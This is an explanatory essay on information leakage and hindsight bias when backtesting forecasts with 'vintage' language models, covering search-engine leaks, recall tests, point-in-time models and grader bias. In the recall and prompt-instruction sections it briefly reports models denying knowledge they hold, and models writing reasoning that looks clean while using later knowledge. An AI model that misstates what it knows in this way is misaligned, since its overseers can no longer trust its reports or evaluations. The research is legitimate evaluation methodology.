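Instruction tuning needs thousands of example answers, and the easiest way to get them is to have a modern model write them, as GPT-1900's makers did. Each answer can carry a later fact or a modern assumption into the vintage model. Luo and colleagues warn that the same can happen when a modern model only grades the answers, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

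The TypewriterLM team accepted an answer only if all its words came from a passage published before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any numbers had to come from the passage too. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. The team then trained its own pre-1913 model to write questions for 287,860 more.

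This should keep out most explicit facts, though modern models still filtered the examples for quality. The version tuned on the larger set correctly dated the International Labour Organization to 1919. Luo and colleagues have not found the source of this fact, so it may have been in the training text all along.

### Leaks from web search

Most forecasting systems built on modern models search the web. In a backtest, researchers restrict the search to pages from before the date of the question. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 settled Metaculus questions, then had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

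For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41%, at least one page stated the answer. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

One question, from November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Missing information can reveal the outcome just as well. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the filter let through a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

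El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ended. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Clean pages therefore barely improved this model's forecasts, and nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks. The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, and they showed the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones around them.

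Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A search engine ranks old pages using present-day information about what matters. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Even if every page is old, these results give a forecaster a hint on a question about 2020.

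The best remedy is to save the pages when someone first asks the question, which keeps out later edits and sidebars. The forecasting company FutureSearch has built a collection like this, but El Lahib and colleagues note that it still uses live Google results to rank the saved pages, so the ranking can still contain hints about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older search model, and accept that the results may be much worse. Printed newspapers are a convenient source of fresh evidence for a vintage model because nobody can edit an old issue, although a catalogue can misdate it.

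### Questions that give away their answers

Backtests use questions that already have answers, and sometimes that fact is enough to work out the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" in 2025. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore rule that answer out.

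Some published backtests have the same problem. A 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues used questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have settled by January 2024 only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the benchmark's questions had settled early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason, the same share of known answers as in the example with a Brier score of 0.225.

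The wording of some questions gives away the answer. In 2025, Dai and colleagues had a model write questions from news reports, and Paleka and colleagues correctly answered over 80% of the yes/no questions using weak classifiers that relied on shortcuts in the questions. One question, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

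Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Questions about the 1930s that have deadlines easily meet this condition, because the deadlines have passed, but they can still be suspiciously specific.

### The recall test for TypewriterLM

Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM in June 2026, along with a way to look for leaks. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. For the test, they used the 2,344 Wikipedia events from their version of the talkie chart.

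They used these events in two ways. The first was the surprise curve, which rises after the cutoff for talkie, TypewriterLM and other vintage models. Surprise rises from 1.455 to 2.038 bits per byte for GPT-1900, and from 1.671 to 2.254 for Mr. Chatterbox, a small model trained on Victorian books. Luo and colleagues warn that the rise doesn't prove that nothing leaked. An average can hide a few leaks. If ten out of a thousand later events became as unsurprising to TypewriterLM as earlier ones, its average after the cutoff would fall by less than 0.004 bits per byte.

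The second use was the recall test, in which a model had to identify and date an event from its description. The researchers dropped descriptions that contained a year, as well as events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small modern model from Google, could not identify and date correctly. This left 1,744 events. Gemini then marked the vintage models' answers by two standards. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the description, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

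| Model | Cutoff | Strict, before cutoff | Relaxed, before cutoff | Strict, after cutoff | Relaxed, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, large tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small tuning set | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
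| GPT-1900, chat | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The excellent-looking figures for events after the cutoff must be compared with the figures for events before it. TimeCapsuleLLM failed every strict question about its own period, so its failure on later events is not evidence of what it has read.

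Suppose ten later events had leaked into each model's training text, with as much coverage as events from before the cutoff usually get. The tuned TypewriterLM passes the strict test on only 6.2% of the events it should know, so the chance that it would fail on all ten leaked events is 0.938¹⁰, or 53%, and the test would probably miss the leak. The chat version of talkie passes on 34.5%, so its chance of failing on all ten is 1.5%. Talkie's score of zero on later events is therefore much better evidence against a leak than TypewriterLM's near-zero score. Leaked events probably get less coverage than this, which would make both models more likely to fail on them.

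Talkie's score of zero is misleadingly low. The chat model passed no strict question about anything after 1930 in the final run, but it can name Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and in an earlier run of this test it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Answers vary from run to run, so a researcher should ask each question many times and in several wordings.

The two talkie rows show another difficulty. Tuning raised the relaxed rate after the cutoff from about three events to about nine. It may have added knowledge of later events, but recall of earlier events also rose about sixfold, so tuning may just have made the model better at answering questions. Comparing the base and chat versions can't distinguish between these explanations.

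### Other checks and what they miss

A researcher can search the training text for words that nobody used before the cutoff. The search has to use words that the cleaning rules did not look for. If the rules deleted every document containing "Hitler", finding no "Hitler" afterward does not show that the remaining documents were written before the cutoff.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, counts of words like "gestapo" fell to zero because the rules targeted them. Dates were a better test because the rules treated them only as supporting evidence. The number of phrases with a year from the 1920s to the 1950s fell by between 46% and 72%, depending on the decade. Kocur attributes the remaining phrases to misread dates and to old texts about the future, such as a humorous story from 1905 set in 1953.

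False alarms are common when searching for modern words and dates. "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press in 1914, and the full name of the later communist state, the Polish People's Republic, appears in political writing from 1905 to 1907. Missing a modern text is worse, because a modern book that avoids such words and dates will pass. After fixing the rules, Kocur read samples of the most doubtful remaining documents and found a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920.

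**Asking about known facts.** Recall questions can also locate a model's real cutoff. *FinCutBench* (2026) does this for financial knowledge, by measuring a model's accuracy month by month and estimating where it starts to decline. A weak model will hide its leaks in such a test, as TimeCapsuleLLM would. A strong one may deny what it knows. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that year, and it said it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, they add, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.)

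Sarkar and Vafa checked a model's answers for events that no one could have predicted. They gave Llama 2, a model from Meta, excerpts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. They asked it for each company's risks in 2020 and told it to use only information available at the time of the call. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although it did not exist when the calls took place.

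Some leaks were less obvious. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% when the researchers repeated the exercise with calls from 2018, one year earlier. A careful analyst might have mentioned a pandemic in either year, so no single answer proves leakage, but the increase is hard to explain without it.

They also asked the model to pick the winners of US House elections. In races decided by between 0.5% and 2% of the vote, it was right 70 to 80% of the time, when a model that didn't know the results should have been right about 50% of the time. The prompts included biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. If its editors had updated them after the vote, the prompts may have leaked some of the results.

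This check would suit vintage models well. A model with a 1930 cutoff should do little better than chance at predicting the closest congressional races of the 1930s, and there were enough of those races for a proper test. A score well above chance would show leakage, but a score near chance wouldn't rule it out, as Sarkar and Vafa stress. The model might still know about other events after its cutoff. For example, talkie's books are more likely to mention the New Deal than a narrow House race in Ohio.

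**Changing the date.** In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a few economic statistics and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt was dated May 2005 and told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt contained the same numbers and instruction but was dated February 2030. A model that follows the instruction uses the same information both times, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

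None of the three models tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed. In one example, Kimi-K2 forecast that the US central bank's interest rate would reach 5.0% in May 2006, and it did. Its explanation cited only the 1990s and general rules about inflation. One correct forecast could be luck, and a reader can't tell from the explanation whether the model already knew the outcome.

A model could fail this test without using leaked knowledge, for example because it predicts different conditions in 2030 than in 2005. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by changing the date from one future year to another, which had a much smaller effect. A model could also pass despite using leaked knowledge, if it used the same knowledge for both dates.

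### Telling a modern model to forget

Göttlich and colleagues argued that no prompt can make a modern model fully ignore what it knows, and the newest evidence supports them. If a prompt could do this, nobody would need a vintage model for forecasting tests.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on about 470 questions from Metaculus. Some questions had settled before the earliest model's cutoff and the rest after the latest. The models did much better on the earlier questions. The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the advantage on the earlier questions would have disappeared, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

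The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran through the end of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, so better forecasting doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions.

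Asking the models to reason step by step first did not remove the advantage, even though about 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Models trained specifically to reason wrote the cleanest explanations but had larger Brier score gaps than the others (0.097 against 0.067). Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor check for leakage.

In *Total Recall?* (2025), a paper from the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past growth figures as first published. The answers mixed the first figures with later revisions, whichever version the researchers requested. They also found suggestive evidence that the model's estimate for one quarter drew on the quarters that followed, even when they told it to ignore those later quarters.

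Telling the model to use only information available at the time helps only a little. When Sarkar and Vafa left out that instruction, mentions of COVID-19 rose from 6.8% to 12.2%. Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't work reliably either. GPT-4 identified 70% of companies from excerpts of their earnings calls with the company's name blacked out, and 61% when the products were missing too.

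Researchers have responded with stricter prompts. A trading prompt in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tells the model that decisions based on later memories are "a violation of these instructions". The paper's own method is instead meant to subtract the remembered outcome while the model is producing its answer. The newest model in Li and colleagues' study was GPT-5.1, and later models may follow such instructions better. A researcher relying on that would have to repeat the comparison with questions whose outcomes the model can't know.

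### Models with a new cutoff every year

Financial researchers often take a more expensive approach and train a separate "point-in-time" model for each year. They can test each model on the year after its cutoff, then give the same questions to a later model whose training data includes the outcomes. The difference between the two models' scores is an estimate of the bias from training on the outcomes.

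Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, did this with twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, dating each page by the year a crawler saved it. A page saved in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain news from 2016. This method applies the archive remedy to training data and avoids most of the dating problems that affect scanned books.

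The models rated 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and these ratings were compared with the next day's returns. When each model rated headlines only from the year after its cutoff, a typical difference in its rating (one standard deviation) went with a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the return. When the 2024 model rated every year's headlines, the figure was 0.330. Having read about the period therefore made the model look about 17% better at predicting returns.

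Yan and colleagues also looked at where the two sets of ratings disagreed. A one-standard-deviation difference between the later model's rating and the earlier one's was associated with another 26.4 basis points of return, which was highly significant. The differences in the later model's ratings therefore contained real information about returns, but this premium doesn't mean that the bias nearly doubled the result.

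PIT-4B, a larger series of the same kind, improved from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points. ChronoGPT showed no significant premium, but its ratings hardly predicted returns, so this result doesn't show that it leaks the least. Like TimeCapsuleLLM in the recall test, it may have been too weak to show a leak.

The later models may also be slightly better at interpreting headlines. DatedGPT's average on general tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 version. Yan and colleagues think better training data is unlikely to explain the premium, partly because the leak-free PIT-4B models performed about equally well in every year after 2014. Comparing two neighbouring versions on headlines that neither was trained on would show whether the later one interprets them better.

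Researchers could run the same experiment on historical events with the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. They could ask versions with early and late cutoffs the same questions about the 1930s and measure how much better the late one does. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would show how well a model scores when it has read about the outcomes, which would help in judging any vintage model that appears to do well.

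## How knowing the outcome shapes the questions and the grading

Even if a vintage model passes every leakage check, hindsight can still affect the test, because the people who run it know what happened. They choose the events, describe them and decide whether an answer counts as correct. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias that psychologists have measured since the 1970s.

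### The Gurkha experiment

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reported the founding experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

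One group got only the passage. Four other groups got the passage with an extra sentence at the end saying how the war had turned out. Each of the four got a different ending, so three of the endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
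| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column come from four separate groups, and they add up to 171%.

Fischhoff repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its estimated odds. False reports had this effect too, and the odds rose most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

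Some of this increase could be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, describe an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, a sensible person will conclude that blue balls are probably more common than they had thought. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the estimate rises to 57%. By the same reasoning, a Gurkha victory would be evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than the passage suggests.

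The eighty new students in Fischhoff's second experiment did not have this excuse, because they read the passages with endings and were asked to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The right answer was whatever the students without an ending had said. The new students still overestimated the probability of the reported outcome by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students who knew the ending guessed the answers of students who did not, and overestimated by 8.7 points.

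The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the sentence about cautious officers at 5.78, and students who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Someone who knows the history of the 1930s is in the same position when reading a vintage model's forecast of that decade, because the sentences that match what happened stand out and the rest look like padding.

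### Remembered forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth also tested whether people misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students for the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

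About two weeks after making their forecasts, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, the share was 84%. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened. Across all groups, 57% of students mostly remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had.

The distortion could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical recollections. For an original forecast of 10%, these lines give a remembered forecast of about 58% if the student believed the event had happened and 13% if not. The 58% is a rough estimate, because unlikely events seldom happened and so there were few such memories to fit.

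A researcher can prevent this drift in a vintage model's forecasts by saving its answers, but the researcher's own expectations still drift, including any memory of having found a certain passage promising before looking up the facts.

### How large the bias is, and where it comes from

Two meta-analyses give similar estimates. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect on one judgment is modest, but it shifts most people's judgments in the same direction, so averaging over more graders will not remove it.

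FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found the bias. Seda and colleagues did not find it in a preregistered attempt in 2025 and concluded that the experiment has low replicability. The bias in general has far more evidence behind it than the original paper, but these mixed results are a reason not to treat ten percentage points as a constant.

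Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people immediately fit the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so effortlessly that they don't notice, and afterward can't remove it. He also suggested that people who know the ending work backward from it, as someone might solve a maze from the exit and never see the wrong turns. A third possibility is that they start from a probability of 100%, because the event did happen, and don't adjust downward far enough.

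In a 2012 review, Roese and Vohs distinguished three levels of hindsight bias. Memory distortion is misremembering what one predicted, as the students did with Nixon's trips. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, given the conditions at the time. Foreseeability is the belief that one knew it would happen, or could have known. One level can occur without the others. For example, a historian may think that the slump of the 1930s was inevitable after 1929 but that nobody in 1929 could have known how deep it would be.

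The belief that an outcome was foreseeable does the most harm when people judge forecasters. In negligence cases, courts must decide what a defendant should have done with the knowledge available before an injury, but they hear the case only after the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) argue that precautions which seemed reasonable beforehand may therefore look inadequate at the trial. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, describes an extreme case in which an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in jail for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. Someone who thinks the war in 1939 was easy to foresee may be just as harsh on a model with a 1930 cutoff that gave war a 15% chance, and may also accept a vague remark about German resentment as a prediction.

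### What reduces it

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helps. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites later experiments in which people still had difficulty even when they had an incentive to act as if they didn't know the outcome. Attempts to find effective remedies have been "largely unsuccessful", according to a paper on lawsuits against auditors that Conklin (2022) quotes.

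The best-supported exception is arguing for the outcome that did not happen. Arkes and colleagues tested this in 1988 with neuropsychologists who estimated the probabilities of a patient's possible diagnoses, some after learning which one was correct. Giving a reason for each diagnosis first reduced the bias. But the exercise has to be short. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that asking people for ten ways an event could have gone differently made the bias worse, apparently because people struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched.

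Writing down even one good reason why Germany might not have invaded Poland is useful. For example, the two governments signed a ten-year declaration of non-aggression in January 1934. A grader who has just noted this will probably find 15% a less foolish answer for a model to give from the standpoint of 1930.

### Which events reach the list

The lists used for the surprise curves contain only events that happened, so they can't test forecasting. They also contain only a tiny fraction of those events, chosen by people who knew what came next. A newspaper editor choosing anniversaries includes the founding of a party that later took power and leaves out the founding of its forgotten rivals, though the parties may have looked alike at the time.

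In the 2019 paper *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues measured how far contemporaries and historians differ about what is important. They used diplomats' own markings, such as urgency and secrecy, to estimate how important nearly two million American diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 had seemed when they were sent. They compared these estimates with government historians' later selection of cables for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record. How important a cable had seemed at the time was a poor guide to whether the historians chose it. Machine learning models identified some of the chosen cables, but missed many others and flagged many that the historians had passed over.

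A list of remembered events is therefore very different from the list of questions that an informed person would have written beforehand. This can lower a model's score if the list is full of events that started small and that nobody had reason to notice, or raise it if the questions hint at what happened. For example, "Will Germany and Poland be at war before the end of 1939?" hints at both the countries and the date. Someone writing ten-year questions at the end of 1930 would have had no reason to choose 1939 as the deadline, and would also have asked about France and Italy, or Poland and the Soviet Union.

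Selection can also enter through the background material in a prompt. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models play the managers of a company that must reinvent itself in nine periods from 1990 to 2040. Each period began with a briefing of facts from before its start date. Ghosh points out that the choice of facts can depend on what happened next even when every fact is correctly dated, and calls this "briefing-selection leakage". For example, mentioning hypertext in a briefing for January 1990 singles it out from hundreds of other technologies of the time. Such a briefing would leak hindsight even to a vintage model with a perfect cutoff.

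The training text has the same problem on a larger scale, because later generations chose which old texts to keep. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans called this a "shadow of the future" on past data. Complete runs of newspapers should be less affected, since editors chose the contents of each issue at the time, but later interests also influence which newspapers libraries keep and scan.

### Descriptions that nobody could have written

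The philosopher Arthur Danto showed in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that hindsight can be part of a sentence's meaning. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including what is in people's minds, and instantly writes it down. This chronicler's record of 1618 couldn't contain the sentence "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618". The sentence is true and describes an event in 1618, but only someone who knew that the fighting lasted until 1648 could have written it.

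Danto called these narrative sentences. They refer to at least two events at different times and describe the earlier one in terms of the later. Anniversary features and timelines contain many of them, because the later event is usually the reason for including the earlier one.

A narrative sentence tests a model on more than one event. Suppose a vintage model gives Franklin Roosevelt a 1 in 8 chance of winning the 1932 election and, if he wins, a 1 in 64 chance of also winning the next three. In "Roosevelt wins the presidential election", his win accounts for 3 bits of surprisal. In "Roosevelt wins the first of his four presidential elections", the four wins together account for 9 bits. Both sentences describe the 1932 election, but the second is true only if Roosevelt also wins in 1936, 1940 and 1944.

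Hindsight can also affect descriptions of events from before the cutoff. "The Wall Street crash marks the beginning of the Great Depression" describes October 1929, which is within talkie's training period, but its author knew about the following decade. Sentences like this raise the surprise scores of events from before the cutoff, so they can make the rise at the cutoff look smaller.

Descriptions written after the outcome can also make a prediction task too easy. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict the decisions of UK employment tribunals from texts written after those decisions. The models scored higher than legal experts who read the same case summaries, but they had learned to rely on a few retrospective phrases, which inflated their scores. The paper's most direct remedy is to train on documents written before the decision.

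Deleting obvious giveaways does not remove every clue to the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines medical test cases from hospital records. A filter can remove the names of diagnoses, but the words that most helped a text classifier predict the diagnosis were mainly descriptions of symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, which a list of diagnosis names doesn't cover. Some of these words describe what any doctor would have known on the first day. Others may be there because the person who wrote the summary knew the diagnosis and recorded the symptoms that fitted it, and the text alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

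For historical events, a researcher can replace later summaries with newspaper reports from the day. A reporter in November 1932, for example, could not mention Roosevelt's three later election wins. This removes hindsight from the wording but not from the choice of events, because the researcher still needs a reason to look up that day rather than the day before.

### Grading with the answer in hand

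People grade a decision differently when they know how it turned out. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment from June 2023 in which 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors read six cases and marked the trainee's diagnostic decision from 1 to 10. Marks of 5 and below counted as insufficient. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which said whether the patient had done well or badly. The same decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

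A probability with a settlement rule can be scored without a grader's judgment, but free text needs a grader to mark it and to decide whether a passage matches the event at all. Ghosh's simulated company illustrates how knowing the answer can affect this. In each of six historical periods, three departments wrote memos with two proposals each, and a board then chose one direction for the company. A judge, played by the same language model as the managers, revealed what had happened and gave marks out of 10. In all 24 periods (six in each of four runs), the judge rated the company's recognition of the coming change above its choice of what to build, by 1.9 points on average.

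Ghosh interprets this as a gap between foresight and commitment, like one that management researchers have described in real companies. A simpler explanation is that the memos could mention many technologies, but the board had to pick one. In one run, a memo from 2008 listed a revival of neural networks as something to watch. The judge could credit the company with foreseeing the revival because it knew the outcome, while a judge without that knowledge would have had to treat it as one item on a list. The players also knew the history, so the marks can't measure foresight in any case, and Ghosh warns that the judge labelled the foresight after the fact.

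False endings like Fischhoff's could be used to measure how much of a match comes from the grader. Suppose a vintage model writes twenty paragraphs about the future of twenty small towns. Graders who know what happened to each town say that fifteen paragraphs fit. Graders who don't know get each paragraph with four possible histories of the town, one true and three invented, and pick the one that fits best. Guessing would give them five correct answers. If they get six, most of the fifteen matches came from knowing the answer.

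Blind grading only works for events whose outcomes the graders don't already know, which is why Fischhoff chose an obscure colonial war. Graders reading a paragraph about Germany in the 1930s would already know what happened next.

### Language models as graders

Luo and colleagues used a modern model, Gemini, to grade the recall test for TypewriterLM, and any large test with free-text answers is likely to need a machine grader. Whether these graders show hindsight bias depends partly on where their information about the outcome came from.

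When the outcome is in the prompt, recent models can do better than Fischhoff's students. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) adapted Fischhoff's second experiment to 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate call, Jhang told them that it had happened and asked them to estimate again, ignoring this. Jhang had preregistered the hypothesis that the second estimate would be higher, but it was slightly lower for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two reasoning settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash (by 4.0 points at the high setting and 1.9 at the low one). The models seem to have overcorrected, although Jhang does not claim to know the cause.

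The result depends on the instructions. Dropping the request to set the outcome aside raised Sonnet 5.5's second estimate by 3.9 points. When Gemini at its high setting gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its average shift went from 4.0 points too low to 0.5 points too high. Everyday situations are much easier to reason about than wars and elections. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines did shift their judgments in the direction of hindsight bias.

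Christian and Mazor found that instructions to ignore information can backfire badly. They gave two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far apart the two answers were in log-odds. For Qwen the average gap was 1.34, and it grew to 5.46 when the researchers asked the model to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender. For GPT-4.1 it grew from 3.85 to 9.24. (The instruction did partly reduce the average preference for some groups, while making individual answers less like the blind ones.)

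Their solution, which isn't available to people, is to have a model send the question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of itself and see what the copy answers. A researcher could similarly have one copy of a grader judge how specific and well argued a forecast is before another copy learns the outcome.

However, that removes only what was in the prompt. A fresh copy of a modern model has still been trained on text that says who won the election of 1932, and Li and colleagues found that telling models to forget such things left about half of their advantage in place. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, show how this kind of knowledge can affect a score that does not appear to involve forecasting. They had language models rate financial texts for qualities such as sentiment. If the prompt revealed that the ratings would be used to predict share returns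 or earnings, the ratings shifted toward that goal and predicted better, but only for the period before the model's knowledge cutoff.

A grader's prompt should therefore leave out what the marks are for and any earlier marks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that a previous score in the prompt can pull a model's new score toward it. In the one case where the paper tested remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

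Another vintage model with the same cutoff could judge a forecast about the 1930s without knowing how the decade went. Current vintage models are probably too weak to be useful graders, given their results on the recall test.

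## Counting the misses behind striking predictions and rediscoveries

Blind grading doesn't help if the graders see only the passages that came true. If a user samples a vintage model a thousand times and posts only the best answer, readers can't tell how impressive it is without seeing the other 999. Readers of novels have made a similar mistake for more than a century, noticing the predictions that came true and ignoring the rest.

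### The Titan and the Titanic

In 1898 the American writer Morgan Robertson published *Futility*, a short novel about a British liner called the Titan, the largest ship in the world and supposedly unsinkable. One April the ship hits an iceberg in the North Atlantic and sinks, killing most of its passengers. The Titanic did the same fourteen years later, and the Library of Congress (2012) calls the two ships almost identical in dimensions and speed.

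Journalists have found more matches. Time's *Author ‘Predicts’ Titanic Sinking, 14 Years Earlier* notes that the Titanic was only 25 metres longer than the Titan. Mental Floss' *The Novel That (Seemingly) Predicted the 'Titanic' Disaster* adds that the Titan hits the ice near midnight, on the starboard side, and carries only as many lifeboats as the law requires. South China Morning Post's *Rewind, book* includes a matching location, as the Titan sinks 400 miles from Newfoundland.

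These lists usually leave out the differences. The Titan is sailing from New York rather than to it, and nearly everyone on board dies, while about 700 of the 2,200 people on the Titanic survived. Earlier in the voyage the Titan cuts a sailing ship in half, and after the wreck a disgraced naval officer fights a polar bear on the iceberg. Some people have also invented matches. The host of the television series *One Step Beyond* told viewers that the Titan sank on her maiden voyage, which Titanic Wiki notes is untrue. Robertson reissued the book in 1912, after the disaster, with a new title and some changes, particularly to the ship's displacement. Anyone comparing the ships' sizes therefore needs the 1898 edition, of which few copies survive.

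Multiplying the odds of the remaining matches makes them look too unlikely if related details are counted as separate coincidences. Some made-up figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose one fictional shipwreck in ten involves an iceberg, one in twelve happens in April, one in ten is near Newfoundland and one in ten involves a shortage of lifeboats. Multiplied together, these give one chance in 12,000. But icebergs reach the Atlantic shipping lanes mainly in spring, and mainly near Newfoundland. Once the author has chosen an iceberg, April might have a chance of one in four, and Newfoundland is close to certain. The shortage of lifeboats was also fairly predictable, because the British rules on lifeboats had not kept up with the size of ships, and Robertson had been a sailor. If we give it one chance in two, the combined odds are about one in 80.

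Robertson also had real wrecks to draw on. The American steamer Arctic sank off Newfoundland in 1854 after a collision, and its lifeboats had room for fewer than half of those aboard. The Atlantic, owned by the same company as the Titanic, was wrecked off Nova Scotia on 1 April 1873. The name Titan is harder to explain, although it is an obvious choice to name the world's largest ship after a giant.

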